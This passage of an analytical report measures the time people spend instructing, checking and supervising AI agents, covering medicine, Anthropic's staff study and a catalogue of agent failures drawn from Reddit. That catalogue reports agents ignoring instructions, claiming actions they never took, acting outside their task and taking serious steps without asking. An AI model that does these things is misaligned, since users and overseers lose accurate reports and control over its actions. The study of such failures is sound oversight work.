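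The totals are averages, and no single report takes the average time. In the good case, the specialist spends 28 minutes on three reports out of four and 68 minutes on the fourth, which is longer than writing it by hand would take. Someone who has tried the agent only once or twice could easily misjudge it.

Writing standing instructions also takes time up front. If the specialist spends two hours writing them and then saves 22 minutes per report, the savings exceed those two hours with the sixth report, which takes half a year if the report is monthly.

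The condition also assumes that the specialist corrects the report by hand. If the agent makes the corrections instead, the specialist has to check the report again each time. Suppose every attempt is equally likely to be wrong, each new instruction takes three minutes, and the specialist checks the whole report after every attempt. The reliable agent needs an average of 1.33 attempts, and the total falls from 38 minutes to about 36. The unreliable agent needs 2.5 attempts, and the total rises from 67 minutes to 100. A clear correction should make the next attempt better than the last, so 100 minutes is probably too high. Even so, when an agent often gets things wrong, it can be better to correct the report by hand than to keep prompting.

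*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of correcting an AI draft. Nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, editing an AI draft directly or telling the AI how to change it. Giving instructions took less effort than direct editing but was less precise and introduced errors.

### Why a worker may check too little

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, put a similar sum into a mathematical model. A worker can do a task by hand, delegate it without checking, or delegate it and check the result. The expected cost of delegating and checking is

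C_a + C_v(s) + (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × C_w.

C_a is the cost of having the AI do the task, which could include instructing it. The worker puts effort s into checking the output, at a cost of C_v(s). The output is wrong with probability 1 − p_a, and when it is wrong, the worker notices with probability φ(s). A worker who notices an error then does the task by hand, at a cost of C_w. In a variant of the model, the worker redoes only part of the task, as the specialist does with the report.

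Unlike the break-even condition, the formula shows why careless checking looks efficient, because workers redo work only when they catch an error. If the specialist didn't check the unreliable agent's report at all, the report would take 8 minutes instead of 67, but six reports in ten would go out with mistakes.

Whether checking is worthwhile therefore depends on who bears the consequences of mistakes. Suppose a quarter of the agent's reports contain a serious error, which a 20-minute check always finds and 40 minutes of work puts right. Checking and fixing then take an average of 30 minutes per report and prevent a bad report one time in four. This is worthwhile if the harm from a bad report is equivalent to losing more than 30 ÷ 0.25 = 120 minutes of work. A bad report might mean an hour of awkward explanations for the specialist, while the employer might have to replace the wrong equipment,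 at a cost equal to ten hours of work. The employer would want the check, even though the specialist would be better off skipping it.

In the model, the worker's incentive to check falls short of what the employer needs when

b_I + l_I > ξ × (b_W + l_W).

Here b is the benefit of success and l is the loss from failure, with I for the institution and W for the worker. The symbol ξ (xi) is the weight the institution gives to the worker's effort. Huang and colleagues think this condition usually holds, because an institution tends to have more to gain or lose than any one worker and bears only part of the burden of that worker's effort.

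A better agent can widen the gap. If only 5% of the reports are wrong, checking takes 22 minutes on average, but it is now worthwhile only if a bad report would cause a loss of more than 440 minutes. The employer, who would lose 600 minutes, still wants the check, but the specialist has even less reason to do it. In a model by Huang and colleagues, a more capable AI can likewise lower the quality of some people's work, because people who are poor at checking start to delegate tasks they used to do well themselves. This happens even though everyone in the model judges the AI's reliability correctly and chooses sensibly.

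An employer could reward checking directly, and in the model this makes more people check. But the model assumes the employer can see how much effort the worker puts in, and often an employer can see only that someone opened the document and clicked "approve".

Huang and colleagues show how to estimate the model's quantities from data on a clinician who read 38 chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 cases. The AI alone did so in 14 cases. With the AI's output, the clinician did so in 15 cases and took about a third less time than when working alone. From these figures, they infer that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. One clinician and a difference of two cases are too little evidence to draw conclusions about radiology, and Huang and colleagues present this only as an illustration. But it shows how a department that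 recorded only reading times could mistake weaker checking for an improvement.

How well people check output depends on their ability as well as their incentives. Rewarding the developer who released the feature in Go would not have helped much, since they had already read every line. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) models a firm in which checking and correcting take up the time of workers or senior experts. It assumes that people can verify output only within their own field. If AI takes over the workers' routine tasks, the firm in the model does best to hire fewer but more knowledgeable juniors.

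### Drafted replies to patients

Some of the best measurements of checking and editing time come from medicine. Many hospitals' record systems can now draft a doctor's reply to a patient's message. The doctor gives hardly any instructions, so most of the time goes into reading and editing the draft.

NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes a study of more than 55,000 patient messages between October 2023 and August 2024. According to NYU Stern, clinicians started from the AI draft in 19.4% of the cases where they saw one. When they did, their median response time was 331 seconds, compared with 355 when they wrote from scratch. Treating these medians as averages gives a rough saving of less than five seconds per message across all the cases where clinicians saw a draft. Spending six seconds looking at each unused draft would cancel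 that saving. TechTarget reports that drafts appeared even when clinicians didn't intend to use them, and the researchers estimated that reading them added considerably to the time per message.

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports a similar result at a hospital that does not work in English, where use was much higher. Clinicians there used the draft in 58% of replies. Those who kept a substantial part of it wrote faster but spent longer reading before they acted. Total response times were about the same, at 153 seconds with a draft and 157 with a blank reply.

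The reason may be that writing is only part of the task. To answer by hand, a doctor reads the message, looks at the patient's record, decides what to advise and then types. A doctor who checks a draft properly skips most of the typing but still does everything else, and also has to read the draft. Drafts also tend to be long. In one example from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, the physician replaced a 103-word draft about knee and elbow pain with a 59-word reply. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of drafted replies and finds that, in real use, clinicians almost always had to edit the drafts and time savings were inconsistent.

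How much editing a draft needs depends on what it gets wrong. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues in which messages about clinical interpretation took the most time each, but scheduling edits were so frequent that they took the most time overall. Giving the software access to the clinic's calendar might prevent many of the scheduling edits.

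*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimated the editing needed by comparing AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written to the same messages. On one set of 300 messages, drafts from three small models contained on average 26% of what the clinician had written. Only 7% of the draft's own content matched the clinician's reply, so the clinician would have had to delete nearly all of it. After the models were trained on past conversations, 15% of the draft's content matched, which left less to delete, but the drafts contained only 16% of the clinician's reply, which left more to add. The models were especially bad at asking patients for more information.

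These estimates probably exaggerate the work. A doctor may be content to send a reply that differs from the one they would have written, and Seegmiller and colleagues didn't time anyone. Drafts from larger models also seem to need less correction. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, asked six clinicians to rate replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. On a four-point scale of editing effort, the record system's own drafts scored 2.38, while those from hybrid systems using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.46 and 1.41. This study didn't measure time either. Better drafts should need less editing, but the doctor still has to check the record to know that a draft is right.

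### Drafted notes of visits

The results for visit notes are somewhat better. An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note, which the doctor edits and approves. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 238 physicians to Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or their usual way of working. Compared with the control group, time spent writing notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%) and by 1.7% with DAX Copilot, though the latter could easily be chance. Physicians used the scribes in only about three visits out of ten, so the saving on those visits may have been larger. They reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally".

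*Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* describes two more randomised trials, in which scribes reduced exhaustion or burnout. Time spent on notes fell in both trials. Consultant360 summarises one of them, by Afshar and colleagues.

Larger or more direct studies without random assignment also find modest savings. Rotenstein and colleagues compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted scribes with others at five US institutions. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports that adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patients. They also saw half a patient more per week, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found a reduction of 73 seconds per patient, or 28%, in an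 emergency department.

Most such studies take their times from the record system, which may not capture all the work. For *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan and Heng, 2026), observers instead timed nine clinicians in Singapore over 169 consultations. With the scribe, documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient. Total time per patient, including preparation, fell only from 13.7 to 13.2 minutes, which could be due to chance. However, the clinicians spent more of the consultation looking at the patient.

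Editing AI-drafted notes takes up some of the time they could save clinicians. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* counts 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements in 200 notes, about nine per note. In interviews for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians complained that the drafts were wordy and read like transcripts. Edited notes can still be long. Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, summarises a study that found a modest time saving but longer notes, which colleagues may later have to read.

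Skipping the check would be dangerous. *For the record*, a review of note-taking tools, cites evidence that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also cites simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Omissions may be particularly hard to catch, because the clinician has to remember something that isn't on the page.

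People's own estimates of how much time they save are unreliable. In the pilot in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, the record system showed a saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, a little over an hour in a five-day week, while most clinicians reported saving hours a week outside clinic time. The two figures cover different groups and slightly different work, but the gap is large. Health workers surveyed for *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* thought generative AI saved them about 26 minutes a day, yet their documentation burden was not significantly different from that of similar people who didn't use it. Because typing is tiring, people may notice its absence more than a few extra minutes of reading.

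### How much checking a machine can do

Software can do part of the checking. For the fault report, a short program could confirm that every total matches the database and that no user's name appears, and send the draft back to the agent until it passes both checks. Suppose this reduces the specialist's checking in the bad case from 35 minutes to 15 and the share redone from 60% to 30%. The total falls from 67 minutes to 8 + 15 + 0.3 × 40 = 35, and the report becomes worth delegating. Someone has to write and maintain the program, so this makes most sense for tasks that come up often.

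The developers Park and colleagues studied on Reddit do a lot of this. Some set up programs that run the relevant test after every change and immediately return any failure to the agent. Others have a second agent, often one using a different company's model, review the first one's code, or they run separate reviews for security, missing tests and needless complexity. One said that the obvious mistakes were already gone by the time they looked at a change. Nobody in these discussions measured how many other mistakes remained.

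When checks are automated, people still have to decide what to check. One developer in the Microsoft interviews thought that nobody would need to read an agent's code if the tests fully captured what the designer wanted, but insisted that people must review the tests and take full responsibility for them. Reviewing tests instead of code can still save a lot of time, because tests are often quicker to read.

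A second agent helps less when the instructions are incomplete. If the specialist forgets to mention that someone imported one week's records twice, the agent will count that week twice, the totals will match the database, and a reviewing agent with the same instructions may well approve the report. Using another company's model makes it less likely that both agents will make the same mistake, but it doesn't supply the missing fact. One developer in the study by Park and colleagues said they reviewed the work themselves to look for "the gap between my intent and the result", because no plan had ever captured everything they meant.

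When the remaining errors are rare, checking every output may not be worth the time. Weiss recommends reviewing at least a sample. At three minutes each, the specialist can check 80 of the help desk agent's answers in four hours a week. If 5% of the agent's answers are wrong, the specialist will almost certainly find some of the errors. If 1% are wrong, there is a 45% chance that all 80 will be correct. Sampling can show whether the agent is getting worse, but it doesn't help a user whose wrong answer was not in the sample. A help desk can probably accept missing some errors on password questions, but a clinic that sends medical advice to patients has much more reason to read every reply.

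## New work: supervising several agents at once

While one agent writes the fault report, the specialist has little to do on that task. Park and colleagues observed some developers using such gaps to start a second agent on a different task, and there is no obvious reason to stop at two. Each agent works alone until it finishes, has a question or gets stuck. If the specialist is busy with another agent then, the agent that stopped has to wait.

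### How many agents one person can keep running

Robotics researchers worked out the arithmetic in the early 2000s, when they wanted one operator to control several robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is roughly how long it can go without attention. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, related the number of robots one person can operate to how long a robot stays active and how long the person spends interacting with it. They called this number the fan-out. For AI agents, it is the span, the number of agents that one person can keep running:

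span = (time an agent runs unattended ÷ attention it then needs) + 1

If each agent runs for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of the specialist's attention, the specialist can deal with four other agents before the first one stops again. The span is therefore 20 ÷ 5 + 1 = 5 agents. A sixth would add nothing, because the specialist is already busy every minute.

When an agent runs for longer, the specialist has more to read and more decisions to judge at the end, and has forgotten more of the details. Longer runs therefore don't necessarily make it easier to supervise several agents at the same time.

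| Runs unattended | Attention then needed | Span |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 |
| 40 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 |
| 60 minutes | 20 minutes | 4 |
| 60 minutes | 10 minutes | 7 |

Longer runs let a person supervise more agents only if the attention each agent needs grows more slowly than the length of its run. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) therefore treated both the design of the interface and the robot's autonomy as determining how many robots a person can manage. A clear account of what an office agent did and why could increase the number of agents a person can supervise as much as a longer run would.

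The formula gives an upper limit. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) point out in *ON THE REDEFINITION OF FAN OUT METRIC FOR HUMAN ROBOT INTERACTIONS* that it assumes ideal conditions, in which the operator switches from one robot to the next in sequence and there are no false alarms. In practice, two agents may stop at once, and then none for a quarter of an hour. The figures below come from the standard queueing model of one person looking after several machines, with running times that vary randomly around an average of 20 minutes and attention times around an average of 5.

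| Agents | Share of time the person is busy | Runs dealt with per hour | Average wait for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 6.6 | 2 minutes |
| 5 | 80% | 9.6 | 6 minutes |
| 8 | 97% | 11.6 | 16 minutes |

With five agents, the specialist is idle a fifth of the time, yet agents wait an average of six minutes for five minutes of attention. The formula would predict 12 runs an hour, but the specialist manages 9.6. Adding three agents recovers most of the difference but raises the average wait to 16 minutes. That delay hardly matters for a monthly report, but it matters a great deal if the agent has stopped halfway through moving people's mailboxes.

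Switching between agents lowers the span further. If the specialist needs two minutes to recall what an agent was doing, each run takes seven minutes of attention instead of five, and the span falls from 5 to just under 4. The drop is largest for short runs. An agent that runs for five minutes and needs one minute of attention has a span of 6 without recall time, but only 2.7 with two minutes of recall per run. The best run length is therefore probably long enough to be worth the switch but short enough to check easily.

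Needless questions have a similar effect. Suppose the 20-minute agent also stops halfway to ask something it could have worked out from its instructions. The supervisor needs two minutes to recall the task and one to answer, so the agent now needs ten minutes of attention for every 20 minutes it runs, and the span is 3.

Users' own habits can also reduce the number of agents they can supervise. Someone who checks an agent every five minutes when it could safely run for twenty gives it more attention than it needs. Trusting the agent too much can also be a problem, because the user may return to find twenty minutes of work wasted.

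### Anthropic's study of its own staff

Some of the most detailed measurements of this work come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. For *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 employees and used the company's employment records, AI-use logs, output measures, staff surveys, Slack messages, calendars and interviewers' scorecards for job candidates. They think Anthropic, which has rebuilt its work around AI, may show what other employers will face later.

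Across all sessions, agents at Anthropic worked more hours than people for the first time in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees personally directed worked six hours for every human hour. In the research organisation, the ratio was 19 to 1.

These ratios depend on how the researchers counted. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, Park Junghwan's (2026) Korean summary of the study, they included the time of subagents (agents started by another agent), left out waits of more than 30 minutes, and assumed that every employee works 40 hours a week. Ten subagents running for an hour thus count as ten hours, even if the employee deals only with the agent that started them. If employees work 50 hours a week, the ratio is 4.8 rather than 6. A ratio of 6 therefore does not mean that the typical employee supervises six agents.

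Agents spent about 80% of the time in these interactive sessions waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck. The waiting time alone is weak evidence for this. An agent that runs for one minute and whose answer takes four minutes to read and reply to also waits 80% of the time, even when its user is doing nothing else. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) adds that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business, and an idle agent may cost the company very little.

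The volume of output is better evidence. The researchers estimated how long it would take each employee, at 250 words a minute, to read everything their agents wrote in a week. Hochstein gives the results by department.

| Department | Hours to read a week's agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
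| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

Engineers couldn't read everything their agents produce even if they read for all 168 hours of the week. An engineer who read agent output for ten hours a week would see about 2% of it. Much of the rest is presumably code, test results and intermediate steps that nobody needs to read in full. But someone has to decide which 2% to read, which was unnecessary when people wrote everything themselves.

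Employees responded by building tools to manage their agents. The researchers call this "meta-work", which includes writing specifications for multi-agent runs, having agents review one another and making dashboards to monitor them. Meta-work rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Hochstein reports that the share was highest in infrastructure teams, at 29%. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that the number of written standing instructions for agents grew from a few hundred to 8,500 in a year.

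An automatic classifier produced the meta-work figures from one-line summaries of 2,000 chats. The figures are shares of sessions, and the share of working time could be quite different. For example, an hour spent reading an agent's output without typing anything is not counted. Staff accounts do point in the same direction, however. In an April 2026 survey described in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), a fifth of the answers to an open question about daily work mentioned a shift from doing the work to "managing Claudes".

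The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, attributes part of the rise to the company's growth and its hiring in non-technical roles. Meeting time rose by 16% among technical staff who do not manage anyone, which Quiroz-Gutierrez takes as a sign that people now spend more time on coordination and decisions. That may be so, but Anthropic tripled in size that year, and growth like that gives engineers more meetings too.

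### Output and hiring at Anthropic

Measured output rose along with this supervision. According to Dominguez, engineers made 5.1 times as many commits (saved sets of code changes) as in December 2025. Data scientists ran 3.1 times as many queries, and legal staff handled 3.1 times as many contracts. The increases were smaller in jobs that depend more on other people's decisions, with 1.7 times as many deals per salesperson and 1.4 times as many hires per recruiter.

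Booming demand for Anthropic's products could explain some of this, so the researchers compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who had not. After allowing for lasting differences between individuals and for changes that affected everyone in a given month, they found that output rose after engineers adopted agents. Engineers deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than code the same person had written by hand in the same month and part of the codebase.

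The design is careful, but engineers chose when to start using agents. They may well have started just as they began a project well suited to agents, and the whole increase would then appear to come from the agents. The researchers acknowledge that adoption was not random and that more code is not necessarily better code. Dominguez trusts the commit count least of all the study's figures. An engineer can save the same work as one commit or five, so a change in habits could raise the count without any increase in useful work.

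Meanwhile, the company hired a smaller proportion of junior technical staff.

| | Early 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors among technical hires | 27% | 9% |
| Juniors among technical staff | 21% | 14% |

In non-technical departments, juniors remained about a quarter of hires. Around a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said in April that they were hiring less because of AI. The table shows only shares, so we can't tell from it whether the number of junior hires fell, or by how much. Token Runner quotes the researchers as saying that technical hiring kept growing in absolute terms. If it had tripled, for example, a drop in the junior share from 27% to 9% would have left the number of junior hires unchanged.

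Hochstein suggests an explanation that fits the change in the work. Junior engineers usually carry out well-defined tasks, which managers now believe agents can do. Managers still want people who can decide what to do with little direction, and hiring managers increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgement in their notes. Hochstein worries that an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually run out of seniors. The company has taken steps to protect existing staff, such as moving people out of threatened jobs, but Wilmers and colleagues concede that none of these steps directly helps juniors it never hires.

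Anthropic has an interest in these results because it sells the agents. It also studied itself and, as Park Junghwan points out, released no raw data that outsiders could use to repeat the analysis. Large gains in output are good advertising, but the company has less reason to exaggerate how long its agents sit idle or how much of their output goes unread, so those findings deserve somewhat more trust.

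These findings may not apply outside Anthropic. One employee described "eternal pressure at Anthropic to move as fast as possible" and to use Claude for everything, and people under such pressure probably start more agents than they can comfortably supervise. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) provides a little evidence on hiring at other firms. Three of the same researchers interviewed people at 58 companies, who described few layoffs but reduced hiring. All 58 companies are Anthropic customers that use Claude, so this is still not an independent test.

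### What a supervisor has to deal with

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), by Microsoft researchers and a co-author from Georgia Tech, catalogues what goes wrong when people hand work to agents. The researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for cases where an agent had carried out a task in a way its user did not expect, and excluded cases where it lacked the ability. With the help of a language model, they found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 categories. The table below lists eight of these categories, and its last column is an inference about the work each failure makes for the user.

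| What the agent does | Share of reported failures | What the user then has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps running without making progress | 15.4% | Notice, stop it and decide whether to start again |
| Ignores an explicit instruction | 13.0% | Find out what this affected and correct it |
| Departs from the expected or agreed plan | 11.5% | Compare the work with the plan, then accept or reverse the change |
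| Reports actions it did not take | 10.3% | Find the gap and get the work done |
| Acts outside the task | 7.5% | Undo the extra changes |
| Stops before the task is complete | 4.5% | Work out what is missing and send the agent back |
| Takes a serious step without asking | 4.2% | Limit the damage, if that is still possible |
| Asks when it should have carried on | 1.2% | Answer the question |

So interventions range from a one-word answer to an investigation. The span formula uses an average, which can hide this variation. If nine runs in ten need three minutes of attention and the tenth needs 23, the average is five minutes, but the specialist who gets the long one leaves every other agent waiting for 23 minutes.

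Most of these failures also don't bring the agent to the user's attention. An agent that stops to ask a question is visibly waiting, but one that is going round in circles looks busy, and one that reports an update it never made looks finished. In one post, an agent had reported changing 15 files, and the user later found that it had not updated one of them. The formula counts only the attention people give, so a supervisor who never finds such failures will appear to have a wide span.

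The percentages are a poor guide to how often each failure happens, because Reddit users post about what annoys or surprises them. Mittal and colleagues checked the percentages against a survey of 73 experienced users. When first asked to recall a failure, only 36 described a specific one that fitted the definition, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. Each participant then read descriptions of five categories and said whether they had experienced them. Of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, but no participant had mentioned it before reading the descriptions. How common a failure was on Reddit had almost no relation to how many participants had experienced it.

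Trends within the Reddit data may be more informative. Failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31% of reports to 21% over the 18 months, while the share of reports in the category that includes running without progress, wasting resources and stopping early grew by an average of 0.6 percentage points a month. Mittal and colleagues suggest that agents have become better at following instructions and that people have responded by giving them larger tasks. If so, supervisors will spend less of their time correcting agents and more of it checking whether long runs are achieving anything.

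### Why people watch poorly for rare failures

Bainbridge based her point about monitoring on Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments. She concluded from them that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens.

In an office, checking on agents also takes time and rarely finds a problem. Five agents that each finish a run exactly every 25 minutes complete 96 runs in an eight-hour day. Suppose one run in a hundred, or about one a day, goes seriously wrong without the agent stopping. Looking at every run for 30 seconds while it is under way takes the specialist 48 minutes a day, and about 95 of the 96 looks find nothing. The look at the failing run may also find nothing, if it comes before the failure has started. A specialist who stops looking will seem more productive on most days, and will probably learn to read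 anything unusual as normal, because it nearly always has been. The developers in the Microsoft interviews rarely monitored their agents during runs, which is understandable given these figures.

In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, participants rated the failures they considered more severe as harder to notice. Those who had experienced a failure rated it as more noticeable than those who only thought it plausible. These ratings are opinions, from only 14 to 17 people per category, but they make low reported rates of failure less reassuring. Only one participant in 14 had known an agent to expose private information, but users can easily miss such an exposure.

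Trying harder to watch the agents helps only for a while, so wherever possible a designer should have software stop them automatically. A simple program can halt any agent that has run for twice its usual time, spent more than a set amount or failed the same test three times. The user then responds to a request instead of watching constantly. Each rule will sometimes halt an agent that was doing well, and these false alarms, like needless questions, reduce the number of agents one person can supervise. The rules can't detect an agent that reports success when it has failed, so someone still has to check the finished work.

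### Requests that all look equally urgent

When agents halt more often, a person who is already busy gets more requests. One Anthropic engineer compared the agents to a child who demands help as if "it's an emergency that my juice box is opened", in the same tone as another child with a bleeding finger.

Suppose the specialist is restoring the company's email when three agents stop. One has finished the fault report. Another needs an answer about which date format to use. The third has found that a departing employee's files will disappear at noon and needs permission to copy them. All three send the same notification, so the specialist has to open them one by one to find the urgent request. By then, most of the disruption to the email work has already happened. On most days the specialist could reasonably ignore all three until email works again, but doing so today would mean losing the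 files.

*Ten challenges for making automation a "team player" in joint human-agent activity* (2004), by Gary Klein, David Woods and three colleagues, sets out what a machine needs in order to avoid this. Hochstein applies two of its requirements to the engineer's complaint. An agent must model what the other people in the activity are doing and what they believe. It must also be able to observe them and infer their current state and intentions.

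A human assistant meets both requirements without trying. At the specialist's desk, the assistant sees the error messages, hears the phone ringing and decides that the date format can wait. The assistant also knows that the specialist hasn't heard about the noon deadline and would want to. An agent that sees only its own task has no basis for either judgement. It can label its request "urgent", but urgency depends on whether waiting would do more harm than interrupting the person's current work, and the agent has no information about that work.

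Such an agent may interrupt for trivial things, or carry on alone when it should have stopped to ask. In the Reddit reports, 276 agents took serious steps without asking, while 81 asked needlessly. People are more likely to post about a deleted folder than a pointless question, so these counts probably don't mean that agents ask too rarely in general. Still, a designer who stops an agent from asking questions to protect people's concentration could easily cause problems worse than interruptions.

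The requirements describe what is missing but not how to build it. Some of it is easy. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that personal agents at Anthropic already monitor employees' email and calendars, so an agent could find out that someone is in a meeting. It is much harder to know that someone who seems free is ten minutes into tracing a difficult fault. Agents can also supply the other half of the comparison by stating with each request what will happen if nobody answers and by when. A message such as "Files deleted at noon" is more useful to the specialist than a label of any colour.

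### Agents that sort other agents' requests

Some employees at Anthropic use an agent to triage requests from other agents. Such an agent could alert the specialist to the noon deadline at once, answer the question about dates from the standing instructions, and hold the finished report until email is working.

Of these three actions, only answering a request reduces the specialist's work and so increases the span. Holding a request back protects the specialist's concentration, but the agent still needs the same attention later. Putting requests in a better order makes urgent ones wait less and others wait more. In the earlier example, an agent that asked one needless question per run had a span of 3. If the sorter answers all such questions correctly, the span returns to just under 4, a useful but modest gain.

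But the sorter will make mistakes. Suppose a team's agents make 100 requests a day, two of them urgent, and the sorter recognises 90% of the urgent ones. On average, it will hold back one urgent request per working week. The specialist might also have reached that request too late without a sorter. But a specialist who trusts the sorter no longer looks through the queue, and so has no other way to find the request in time.

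A sorter also handles only the requests it receives. Agents that get stuck in loops, change the plan without saying so or report work they haven't done send no request, and these failures are far more common than needless questions in the catalogue by Mittal and colleagues. To find them, the second agent would have to inspect the others' work while they run. That is harder than sorting requests, and the second agent, like any reviewing agent, could miss the same errors as the agents it checks.

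The remedy therefore seems best suited to teams with many requests, most of them routine, where a short delay does little harm. Fixed rules can handle the most dangerous cases more reliably than the sorter can. For example, any request to delete data, spend money or write to a customer could go straight to a person, regardless of how the sorter classifies it.

The sorter is one more agent to supervise, and the time this takes counts against the time it saves. Someone has to write its instructions, revise them when the team's work changes and read a sample of what it answered or held back. If the sorter handles 60 requests a day by itself, reading ten of them at a minute each takes ten minutes. Each of the 60 saves a specialist two minutes of recall and one of answering, which adds up to three hours, far more than the sampling takes. With six such requests a day, the saving is only 18 minutes,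 and the specialist would probably do better to correct the instructions of whichever agent keeps sending them.

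## New work: coordinating with other people and answering for the result

The specialist's calculations so far have left out other people's time. Delegating the monthly fault report saved the specialist 22 minutes when the agent was reliable and its work was easy to check. Suppose the agent's report is two pages longer than the old one, and six managers each spend five extra minutes reading it. The specialist still saves 22 minutes, so the change looks like a success at the help desk, but the managers lose 30 minutes in total and the company loses eight minutes a month.

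Colleagues may also have more to deal with. The specialist used to ring the network team about twice a week with a suspected fault. The agent opens a ticket whenever its tests suggest a network fault, which happens fifteen times a week. Someone on the network team has to read every ticket and separate the test results from the agent's guesses. On the phone, they could ask whether the specialist had tried another cable and get an answer in seconds. The network team never chose to use an agent, but it soon has to write and maintain rules about which tests the agent must run first, how it should mark a guess and who may close a ticket.

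### New tasks in Danish workplaces

Employers rarely record this kind of work, so Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, asked workers about it. They surveyed workers in eleven Danish occupations that are highly exposed to AI chatbots, including accountants, customer support specialists, software developers and teachers. With Statistics Denmark, they invited 115,000 workers to each of two survey rounds, in late 2023 and late 2024, and received about 25,000 complete responses each time. They linked the answers to government records of each person's monthly earnings, hours and occupation.

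In the second round, the researchers asked whether chatbots had given people new work. An employer initiative here means encouraging staff to use chatbots, providing a chatbot, or offering training.

| Who reported it | New work because of chatbots | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Users with no employer initiative | Any new work | 12% |
| Users with no employer initiative | Entirely new tasks | 8% |
| Users with an employer initiative | Entirely new tasks | 17–18% |
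| People who had never used a chatbot at work | Any new work | 4% |
| Teachers who had never used one | Any new work | 10% |

Respondents described their new tasks in their own words, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into categories. About 42% of the tasks that involved AI consisted of producing content, such as prompting a chatbot for advertising copy. Reviewing the quality of AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance made up 35%. About 26% involved fitting chatbots into the workplace, for example by writing a policy on their use.

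Teachers are the clearest example of how one person's use of AI makes work for another. Even teachers who have never used a chatbot must now monitor and respond to their students' use. A survey of users alone would miss these teachers. At workplaces where the employer had no chatbot initiative, about 41% of workers had used a chatbot. If 4% of the others had new work because of chatbots, these non-users would make up about a third of all workers there with such work. The true share may be lower, since non-users reported new work more often where employers had an initiative.

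None of this appeared in the employment records. Humlum and Vestergaard compared users and non-users before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, ruling out average effects larger than 2%. Payroll data are therefore a poor way to detect this kind of change, at least in its first two years. The comparison may also miss a small part of any effect, because chatbots had changed the work of some non-users too.

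The survey relied on workers' own judgment of whether chatbots had caused the new work. Its percentages count people, so a teacher who spends ten minutes a week on suspicious essays counts the same as one who spends five hours. The answers also date from late 2024 and concern chatbots, which mostly respond to prompts. Agents produce much more output without anyone asking for each piece, so they could well create more work for other people, but we can't estimate how much more from the Danish figures.

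### More code for experienced developers to review

Open-source software projects keep better records of who does what. Anyone can submit a pull request, a set of proposed changes that other developers review before it joins the project's code. The reviewers are mostly a small group of experienced "core" developers.

Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, studied what happened to this group when GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021. Copilot suggested code as a programmer typed. The preview officially supported five languages, including Python and JavaScript, so the researchers compared projects in those languages with projects in seven others, such as Java and C++, over the year before the release and the year after. They used 2,755 projects owned by Microsoft, whose staff were among the few with access.

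Projects in the supported languages had 17.7% more lines of code added and 4.3% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. Developers also made 2.4% more corrections after submission for a given number of pull requests. A separate analysis divided 1,699 contributors into quarters by how many commits they had made before the release.

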